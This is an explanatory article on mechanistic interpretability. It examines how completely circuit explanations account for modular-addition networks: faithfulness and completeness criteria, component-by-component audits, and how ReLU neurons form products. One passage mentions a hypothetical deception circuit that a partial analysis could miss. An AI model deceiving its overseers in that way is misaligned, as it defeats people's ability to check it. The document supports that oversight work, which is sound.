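# How completely circuit explanations account for the algorithms neural networks learn

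## What does a circuit explanation claim, and what would it mean to cover everything?

A circuit explanation is a claim that named parts of a neural network, connected in a stated way, carry out a stated algorithm. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a network's algorithm in advance. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with the finished weights can run the network and inspect every number in it, but they still have to work out what algorithm it uses.

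*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for recovering a network's method: splitting the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Researchers have carried this furthest in small networks that do arithmetic, where the right answers are known and the whole network can be studied. Even there, an explanation usually leaves a remainder, which is everything in the network's weights, activations (the values that pass through it on a given input) or outputs that the explanation does not describe.

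### The parts of a one-layer transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to add two numbers. The input has three positions, one each for a number a, a number b and an equals sign. The model outputs its answer at the equals sign.

The first component is the embedding, a table that assigns each input symbol a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information between positions. At the equals sign, each head computes how much weight to give each position, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the equals sign's list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output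 to it, so the contributions of different heads are separate terms in a sum.

The MLP layer comes next and has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The output weights then convert the neurons' values into one logit for each possible answer. A logit is an answer's score before the scores are converted into probabilities, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Together, the network's parts contain a little over 225,000 weights. An explanation can use any of these parts as a component. It can also use a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons or of entries in the residual stream.

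*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing machines. The computational level concerns the goal, here addition. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and the steps that lead from input to output. The implementation level concerns the physical or numerical operations. For a neural network, researchers already know these operations completely, since they are multiplications by the weights and simple functions such as ReLU. A circuit explanation is a claim about the algorithmic level. The claim is that the network implements an algorithm, meaning that the algorithm's intermediate quantities correspond to activations in identifiable places and that later parts of the network use them. The correspondence is seldom exact, because training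 rewards right answers and does not require any weight to equal the value in a textbook formula.

### Modular addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed size p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with the example of a clock, where p is 12. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

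The clock also gives a method for adding. Its numbers sit 30° apart on a circle, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°. A full turn leads back to the same position, so 390° lands on 1, the number at 30°, without a separate step for wrapping past 12.

A network works with plain numbers, so it needs coordinates for these points. A point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 has the horizontal coordinate cos θ and the vertical coordinate sin θ, and each coordinate rises and falls in a wave as θ grows. The number a goes at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1. If k is 5 instead, each step is 150°, which puts 10 at 60° and 3 at 90°. Their angles add up to 150°, which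 is again the position of 1.

On a twelve-hour clock, some frequencies fail because they put different numbers on the same spot, as k = 2 does with 1 and 7. A prime p such as 113 avoids this. Since k and p − k produce the same waves up to a sign, 113 leaves 56 different frequencies. Trained networks rely on only a few of them, called their key frequencies. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that earlier studies all reported a separate circuit for each frequency.

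Adding angles when only the coordinates are available takes two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. One can then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly, since for p = 113 the two closest wrong answers score 0.998. But different frequencies give these high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2023 that their trained network adds scores in this way.

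The phase of a wave is its shift along the number line. The wave cos(wa + φ) has phase φ. On the ordinary clock, a phase of −90° moves the peak from 0 to 3 and turns the cosine into a sine. Two neurons with the same frequency can respond most strongly to different numbers because their phases differ. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes every neuron in a trained network by one frequency, a magnitude and phase for its input weights, and a magnitude and phase for its output weights. Across the layer, the output phase is twice the input phase, a regularity that a list of key frequencies alone would omit.

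### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual criteria for judging a circuit explanation come from work on language, not arithmetic. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should supply "Mary", the indirect object. The paper proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task and three criteria for testing it. The circuit only partly met these criteria.

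All of the criteria depend on ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. The choice of replacement affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average value as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar and anything else that is constant across those sentences. A component that only supplies a needed constant can therefore be left out of the circuit with no measured drop in performance.

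Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the performance on the task. Wang and colleagues measured F as the average difference between the logit of the right name and the logit of the wrong name. F(C) is the performance left after ablating everything outside C.

- **Faithfulness** is how well the explained parts alone reproduce what the whole network does. Here it requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
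- **Completeness** is whether the explanation includes every part that the network uses for the task. For every subset K of the circuit, ablating K should affect circuit and network alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- **Minimality** is whether every part in the explanation is needed. For each component v there should be some set K of other circuit components such that, with K already ablated, ablating v as well makes a large difference: |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

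Wang and colleagues explain the need for the second criterion with an imaginary network that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that names only one of them is perfectly faithful. But ablating that circuit leaves the explanation with nothing, while the network still produces the answer through the other circuit. This difference reveals that the explanation left something out. The same network shows why minimality needs the set K. Both circuits belong in the explanation, yet removing any one part has no effect as long as the other circuit is intact.

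Completeness takes the most computation to check. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them and search for bad cases. The measure F is an average over sentences, so a circuit that overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others can still count as faithful.

### Three kinds of coverage

A circuit could pass all of these tests and still be only a list of parts, because the tests compare outputs and don't check what each part does. "Covering everything" can therefore mean at least three things. An explanation may cover the network's outputs by reproducing them. It may cover the roles by showing what each component does, or that it does nothing. Or it may cover the computation by showing how each component gets its result from its inputs.

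Modular addition illustrates the difference. A formula for the logits, checked on all 12,769 input pairs, would cover the outputs. Adding that the MLP layer turns waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b would describe that layer's role. It would still not explain how the layer's 512 neurons do this, when the trigonometric identities require products and no neuron multiplies one input by another.

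Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation's outputs to match the network's, and what they call explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values to match closely at each layer. Agreement in method is more commonly called mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in an informal note titled *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. If two sorting programs had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program.

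An explanation can account for a network's outputs but miss how the network computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, includes an example small enough to check by hand, and a post about the same work on the forum LessWrong gives the weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and should answer "true" when a ≠ b and c ≠ d. Two neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), so one of them equals 1 if a and b differ, and both equal 0 otherwise. Two more neurons do the same for c and d. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

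The researchers then trained a replacement model, a more readable model that imitates parts of the original, on all sixteen possible inputs. It reproduced every output, but used a lookup table in its first layer. Four units each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer "true", and four others detected a matching pair. Its second layer never became active. Anyone tracing the circuit on the replacement would conclude that the original's second layer does no computation of its own, but cutting the link between the original's two layers destroys its answer.

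### New inputs

The mistake makes no difference on the sixteen inputs, but it can on others. Suppose that a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The first neuron of the original network gives 2, the other three give 0, and the second layer gives 2 − 1 = 1, the value for "true", even though c and d are equal. The large difference between a and b has made up for the lack of one between c and d. Someone who knows the two steps can predict this error, but someone who has only a table of sixteen correct rows and the rule they suggest would expect "false".

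Completeness matters in practice mainly because an incomplete explanation may fail to predict behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. An explanation tested on one set of inputs supports predictions about others only if the same mechanism still operates on them and no unexplained part of the network takes over. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a circuit that suffices on test examples may miss edge cases and redundant pathways.

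The risk is greatest when an analyst is trying to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine an analyst who finds no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. Such a circuit could still exist in the other 70%, and they recommend that such reports state how much the analysis covered.

People disagree about whether a network's method matters beyond its effect on predictions. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader took faithfulness to be about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two networks might both multiply correctly on every input, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so faithfulness must require more than matching answers. The reader did not dispute the definition, but cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader has a point if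 prediction is the only goal. But people also want to edit networks and disable parts of them, and two methods that agree on every input may break differently when a part is removed.

How much an explanation needs to cover depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a coarse explanation may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour requires much more precision. Modular addition is a useful test case because researchers can compare an explanation with everything the network does, which they cannot do for a language model. Nobody needs the explanation to predict the network, though, since its 12,769 answers fit in a table.

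## How much of the first modular addition network did its explanation cover?

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained was trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but kept failing on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out what had been changing inside the network before the jump, so they first had to work out how the finished network adds.

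### One sum, step by step

The algorithm found in the network, called Fourier multiplication, applies the same three steps to each of five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. The embedding maps each input to a point on a circle. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers are 14/113 of a full turn apart, or about 44.6°. Ignoring full turns, 100 lies at 140.2°, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640, and 50 lies at 70.1°, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.

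The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine these four coordinates according to the identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of 210.3°, which is where 37 lies.

Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

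A network can do this step easily because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that it can store as weights. The correct answer, 37, scores 0.746 + 0.254 = 1. The wrong answer 45 lies about 3° from 37 on this circle and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 45 lies almost opposite 37 and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, 45 would total 1.40 and 37 would total 5. In the trained network, frequencies 42 and 52 count about 1.5 times as much as the other three.

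### The audit, component by component

Nanda and colleagues compared each component of the network with the formula that the algorithm assigns to it. They usually measured the fit by the fraction of variance explained, which is 100% if the formula matches the component on every input and 0% if the formula does no better than the component's average value.

| Component | Formula or role | Fit | Remainder |
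|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Waves at the five key frequencies | Large at six frequencies, negligible at the other 50 | A sixth frequency that later parts hardly use |
| Attention weights of the four heads | A wave in a minus the same wave in b, at one frequency per head | 97.9% to 99.1% of variance | 1% to 2% of variance |
| Attention outputs | Two heads compute products, two amplify | Products at frequencies 35 and 52 only | Products at 14, 41 and 42, which the MLP layer has to form |
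| MLP neurons | Waves and products of waves at one frequency per neuron | Over 85% of variance for 433 of 512 neurons | 79 neurons, and up to 15% of the variance of each of the others |
| Output map, from neurons to logits | Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency | All but 0.55% of the map's norm | Under 0.55% of the norm |
| Neuron activity along the ten directions | cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) | 93.2% to 98.2% of variance | 2% to 7% of variance |
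| Logits | A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies | 95% of variance | 5% of variance |
| Path around the MLP layer | None | Accuracy stays the same without it | A small contribution to the logits |

The percentages in the table use two different scales. Variance is a squared quantity, so a formula that explains 95% of the logits' variance still misses by about 22% of their typical variation (the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22). A neuron that barely passes the 85% threshold differs from its formula by about 39% of its typical variation. The norm of the output map is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so its 0.55% is already on the unsquared scale. The output map is therefore by far the best-described part of the network, and the neurons are the worst. Most of what the formula misses in the logits must arise before the output map or reach them by the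 path around the MLP layer.

The attention heads can multiply because a head's output is the weight it gives to a position times what it reads there. In two of the heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other, and their product contains the terms that the addition identities need. The other two heads both use frequency 42, but with opposite signs. When one gives more weight to a, the other gives correspondingly less, so their weights for a add up to almost exactly 1 on every input. They also read nearly the same thing from each position, a mixture of all five key frequencies. Together they amplify the waves in a and the waves in b without multiplying them together. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this happens because training penalises large weights, which keeps the embedding small.

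Each neuron's formula has nine possible terms: a constant, four single waves such as cos(wa), and four products such as cos(wa)·sin(wb). Nanda discussed these terms on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. The neurons of one frequency, often more than a hundred of them, vary in only nine independent ways, and only two of these, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), matter for the output. So even the 433 neurons that the explanation describes compute much that the output map does not use.

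The 79 other neurons are a different kind of gap. Nanda and colleagues show only that no single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in any of them. A neuron at 84% could do the same job as one at 86%, and a neuron at 20% could do something else entirely, so falling below the threshold doesn't mean that a neuron is idle or works against the algorithm.

### What happens when formulas replace the parts

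A formula can fit a component well and still miss what the rest of the network uses. To test for this, Nanda and colleagues replaced the components with the formulas and measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single sum, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so it is 0 for a perfectly confident correct answer and 4.73 for an even guess among 113 answers. The finished network's average loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million.

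| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Straight-line approximation in the attention heads | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted polynomials in place of the 433 neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten key directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything except the ten key directions | 5.27 |
| Only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
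| The fitted cosine formula in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No path around the MLP layer | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Substituting the polynomials raises the loss by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and leaves the accuracy unchanged. But this test keeps the 79 other neurons as they are, so it cannot show that the network would work without them. The polynomials also take a and b directly as inputs, so they describe what the neurons produce but not how the neurons compute it from the attention heads' output.

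The two tests on the ten key directions are the most informative. The network performed better with only these directions than it did intact, and worse than guessing without them. This is good evidence that its answers pass through the ten directions and through little else in the MLP layer. Similarly, removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

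Several of the tests, however, edit the network's results for all inputs at once. Nanda pointed out on AXRP that the researchers ran every pair of inputs through the network, collected the results in one large table, and then removed wave patterns from the table. A pattern such as cos(w(a + b)) only exists across many inputs. On a single input, each neuron produces just one number, which isn't enough to tell how much of it belongs to each wave. Nanda called this way of removing waves "reasonable to take issue with". The objection applies to the tests that keep only certain waves in the neurons or in the logits. These show that the correct answers depend on the key frequencies, but don't identify a part that could be disconnected from the running network. The tests on the ten directions avoid the problem, because each direction is a fixed combination of neurons and the same edit works on one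 input at a time.

### Why the network does better without the remainder

Removing every non-key frequency from the logits cuts the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This percentage exaggerates the improvement, because the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. If it were the same on every input and only one wrong answer competed, removing the non-key frequencies would raise it from about 15.2 to about 16.4, or roughly 8%. Those frequencies do not reduce the network's accuracy.

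Nanda and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an increase in loss. Removing the path around the MLP layer raises the loss almost fourfold, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. They acknowledge that this increase is significant, but consider it small enough to ignore because the loss was so tiny to begin with. The increase corresponds to a drop of about 1.3 in the margin, slightly more than the gain from removing the non-key frequencies. By that standard, the 70% fall in loss from removing those frequencies is also too small to count as evidence for the explanation.

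A lower loss is weak support for the explanation, because replacing the logits with a table of correct answers would bring the loss to zero. The cosine formula supports the explanation better than such a table would, because it fits 113 × 113 × 113 logits, over 1.4 million numbers, with only five adjustable coefficients. The evidence for the algorithm is this fit, the periodic structure of the weights, and the rise in loss to 5.27 when the ten directions are removed. The improvement in loss also shows that the remainder, taken as a whole, does not help on this task.

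How faithful the explanation is depends on what one measures. The explained parts give the same answers as the full network, but they do not reproduce its loss, because the cleaned-up version is more confident. Anyone who used the formula to predict the network's confidence in a particular sum would tend to overestimate it. This hardly matters for addition modulo 113, but it would matter if the explanation were meant to find the inputs on which a network comes closest to failing.

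### Restricted and excluded loss

The same edits also work on earlier versions of the network, and this is how Nanda and colleagues studied grokking. They tracked two measures during training:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the algorithm alone.
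- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It measures how well the network would do on those sums without the algorithm.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the loss on the training sums and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network is memorising the sums without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely move. The network is coming to rely on the algorithm even for sums it had already memorised. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly drops. By then the algorithm has been in place for some time, but the memorised solution has been interfering with the answers to unseen sums and only now fades away.

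The same explanation covers almost nothing of the network at pass 1,400 and nearly everything that matters at pass 14,000. In between, the part it leaves out is a second method of producing answers, which works on the training sums but makes the answers to all others worse. An analyst who looked only at the restricted loss halfway through training would see a working algorithm for addition, even though the network still failed on most unseen sums.

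The remainder in the finished network may be what is left of the memorised solution, which would explain why removing it helps. Nanda and colleagues could not check this because they never worked out how the network memorises. Excluded loss also relies on the assumption that memorisation spreads thinly over many frequencies and therefore survives the loss of a few. Nanda said on AXRP that this was not entirely obvious, since the memorised solution might use the key frequencies as well. Nanda was also unsure whether the network has separate parts for memorising and for adding, or gradually turns the weights of one into the other.

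### Other networks and other learning rules

The 95% comes from a single network, which the paper calls the mainline model. Nanda and colleagues also trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and each used three or four key frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it to about a quarter of its original value, so the main result replicated well.

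Results varied more under other training conditions. One network, trained on 80% of all sums instead of 30%, ended up with just two key frequencies. The cosine formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits, yet the network got more than 99.95% of unseen sums right.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking can be steered*, repeated the frequency-removal test on networks trained with other learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Their networks had two layers of 256 neurons and no attention heads, and added modulo 31, which has just 15 frequencies. Some learned by the standard method. For others, the researchers rescaled the training signal so that it was equally strong for every neuron in the first layer. By a measure based on the neurons' outgoing weights, this spread the computation across about 254 neurons instead of about 154.

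The researchers ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights. Then they kept or removed the strongest ones and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen ones. With six frequencies, the accuracy on unseen sums was as follows:

| Change to the input weights | Standard training | Equal signal for every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the six strongest frequencies | 86% | 69% |
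| Keep six random frequencies | 40% | 43% |
| Remove the six strongest frequencies | 19% | 46% |
| Remove six random frequencies | 62% | 71% |

The strongest frequencies mattered more than random ones in every network, and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14. In this respect, the result agrees with the one for the transformer. But the networks trained by the standard method needed about ten of the 15 frequencies to keep their full accuracy, and the other networks still fell a little short with twelve, so the frequencies don't divide cleanly into a few that the network needs and a remainder that only hurts its performance. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Sager and colleagues measured accuracy and would have missed a small fall in loss. They also edited the weights at the input, so the rest of the network had to work with the altered signal, which is a harder test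 than editing the logits at the end.

In these networks, the cosine formula explains 57% of the variance in the logits after standard training and 42% after training with equalised signals. It explains 90% after training with a third rule, deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the target and each layer learns from the correction. Because the figure is low even for standard training, unusual learning rules cannot be the only reason for the drop from 95%.

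Even so, when Sager and colleagues fitted the formula to the training sums of a network from either of the first two groups, the formula on its own gave the right answer to every unseen sum. The networks with equalised signals got about 97.6% of them right. As in the transformer, the formula does better than the network it describes, but here the difference shows in the answers themselves. The network's errors come from the remainder, so the formula doesn't indicate which sums the network gets wrong.

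Sager and colleagues also looked for a second algorithm in the part of the logits that the explanation left out. They compared this remainder across networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, and found a correlation of only 0.235. They take this as a sign that the networks share no second method. That seems right, but each network could still have another method of its own.

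### What "fully reverse engineer" covered

The abstract of the 2023 paper says that Nanda and colleagues "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" their networks learned. The published version of the abstract also says that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks". The first claim is narrower and better supported. The paper identifies how the network represents numbers, what quantities it computes from them, and how it turns these into scores. For the attention heads and the output map, it also shows how the weights produce the result.

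The word "fully" overstates how much of the network the paper explains. The paper doesn't explain why the embedding has a sixth frequency, account for the 79 neurons, or describe what bypasses the MLP layer. The tests suggest that most of this has little effect on the network's answers, although no test removed only the 79 neurons.

The MLP layer is a more serious omission, because the network needs it to work. The paper establishes the layer's role, but its outline of the algorithm states only that the products are "computed in the attention and MLP layers", without explaining how. The fitted polynomials confirm that the products are present in the neurons' activity, but don't explain why applying ReLU to a sum of waves should create them.

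Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer but had treated the layer itself as a black box. One of them, Lawrence Chan, had also co-written the 2023 paper. In their view, recording the layer's output for every possible input does not interpret its inner workings at all, however accurate the record. This is a demanding standard, and someone who only wanted to know which algorithm the network uses could reasonably settle for less.

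Still, the gap is in multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, which Nanda described on AXRP as the hard part of the algorithm. He described everything else as really easy. Two attention heads do some of this multiplication at frequencies 35 and 52, but the MLP layer does all of it at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

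## How does the nonlinear layer do its part, and what happens to the unwanted terms?

The MLP layer is hard to explain because of ReLU. Most other steps in a one-layer transformer multiply by fixed weights, so an analyst can combine consecutive steps into a single multiplication and study it without running the network. A ReLU between two steps prevents this. Yip and colleagues point out that a stack of k linear layers of size m × m reduces to one table of m² numbers, but with ReLUs in between, all k·m² numbers matter.

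Their objection to recording the layer's output for every input also rests on the amount of computation involved. Yip and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, so there are 3,481 possible input pairs, and the MLP layer has 512 × 128 = 65,536 input weights. Checking a record of what the neurons do on every pair takes about 228 million multiplications, the same work as running them. The record is therefore no simpler than the layer itself, and one could make the same kind of record for a layer that had memorised every sum. An explanation of the method has to derive from the weights, for all inputs at once, why the outputs contain waves in a + b.

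### How squaring a sum makes a product

A neuron can only add its inputs before applying its activation function, but the activation function can turn a sum into a product. The simplest case is squaring. If u is a wave in a and v is a wave in b, then (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². The middle term gives the product that the addition identities require, but squaring also produces u² and v², even if the network doesn't use them.

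*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* works this out for a network with one hidden layer, no attention heads and neurons that square their input. Both numbers pass through the same input weights. A neuron's input weight for the number n is cos(wn + φ), and its output weight for the candidate answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), if one sets all magnitudes to 1. The neuron therefore receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2·cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

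Squaring this, and replacing 2cos²θ with 1 + cos 2θ, gives

2·cos²(w(a − b)/2)·[1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

The output weight multiplies the result by cos(wc + 2φ). After splitting the product of two cosines into a sum, the neuron's contribution to the logit of c is

cos²(w(a − b)/2)·[cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The wanted term is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The output phase has to be twice the input phase φ so that it cancels the 2φ that squaring produces. The wanted term therefore does not contain φ, and all neurons with the same frequency contribute the same wanted term, whatever their phases.

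The other two terms in the brackets depend on φ. One of them, 2cos(wc + 2φ), is twice as large as the wanted term and favours the same candidates whatever a and b are, so a single neuron adds poorly.

### Which terms cancel

The unwanted terms cancel when the layer sums neurons with different phases. Three neurons are enough, with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. Doubling these phases gives 0°, 240° and 120°, and multiplying them by four gives 0°, 120° and 240°. The cosines of three angles spaced 120° apart add up to zero, so both unwanted terms vanish and three copies of the wanted term remain. Four neurons with phases 90° apart would fail, because multiplying their phases by four gives a whole number of turns each time, and the unwanted term with four times the phase would remain.

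Trained networks have far more neurons than this and do not place them so neatly. In a network that added modulo 23 with 512 neurons, the phases within each frequency looked randomly spread around the whole circle. The averages of cos and sin over the multiplied phases were close to zero.

To see how much the spread matters, the researchers built networks of 128 neurons from ideal waves and restricted the phases to part of the circle:

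| Range of phases | Loss |
|---|---|
| 72° | 4.82 |
| 144° | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 216° | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With phases from only a fifth of the circle, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 23 answers, which gives a loss of 3.14. Because φ appears in the formula only as 2φ and 4φ, phases spread over exactly half a turn cancel as well as phases spread over a full turn. A range of 216° therefore works better than 288°, since 216° is 36° from a half turn and 288° is 72° from a full turn.

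### The false peaks

The factor in front of the brackets, cos²(w(a − b)/2), is also unwanted. It does not depend on φ, so no spread of phases can remove it. Rewriting it as ½ + ½cos(w(a − b)) and multiplying it by the wanted term shows what is left, per neuron, after the cancellation:

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The last two waves, which peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, come from the two squares in the expansion of (u + v)². Squaring the wave in a multiplies it by itself, which produces the answer to a + a, and squaring the wave in b likewise produces the answer to b + b. The right answer, a + b, gets twice the weight of either because the product uv occurs twice in the expansion.

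The paper assumes that the network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, with the same number of neurons for each and equal magnitudes. The sum of cos(wz) over all the frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −½ otherwise. Counting one neuron per frequency, every candidate therefore starts from a baseline of −½. The right answer rises p/4 above this baseline, and the false peaks at 2a and 2b each rise half as far, p/8.

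For p = 7, there are three frequencies. If a = 1 and b = 3, the right answer is 4 and the false peaks are at 2 and 6:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.5 |
| 2 (1 + 1) | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.73 | −0.5 |
| 4 (1 + 3) | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
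| 5 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.73 | −0.5 |
| 6 (3 + 3) | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.375 |

Frequency 2 hardly contributes, because 1 and 3 lie 154° apart on its circle and their waves nearly cancel before the neuron squares them. The other two frequencies compensate, so the right answer still scores higher than any other by 0.875, or p/8.

This margin is enough because training can enlarge it. If larger weights multiply all the logits by 10, the margin becomes 8.75 and the wrong answers together get a probability of about 1 in 3,000, even though the false peaks remain in the logits. The paper proves that this scaling works for any p and can bring the probability of the correct answer arbitrarily close to 1.

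Someone who knew only the wanted term would predict every answer correctly, but would not know that the runners-up are 2a and 2b, or that the network is most confident when a and b are equal. All three peaks then coincide, and for p = 7 the margin is 3.5 instead of 0.875. A complete explanation should include these facts, even though they never change an answer.

### Which part of ReLU matters

The networks in the earlier experiments used ReLU, not squaring. To check whether squaring is a fair substitute, the researchers behind *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained their 512-neuron network with ReLU and then, without any further training, replaced ReLU with other functions:

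| Function | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| log(1 + e²ˣ) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| x | 4.25 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.89 | 3.6% |

The functions that work differ greatly in shape, but all have an even part, which stays the same when x changes sign. The two that fail are purely odd, so their output changes sign whenever x does. They do no better than guessing, which would be right 4.3% of the time.

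Two neurons whose input phases differ by 180° receive opposite inputs, but their output phases differ by 360°, so their output weights are the same. When the layer sums their activations, the odd parts cancel and the even parts add. Since ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, the ½x terms cancel and the network relies on the ½|x| terms.

The test justifies substituting squaring for the purpose of explaining how the network gets its answers, but it does not show that the two functions agree in every detail. Yip and colleagues found that the ½x term does not cancel completely in their networks. The networks would still get their answers right with the absolute value alone, but the small contribution from ½x increases some of the weakest margins.

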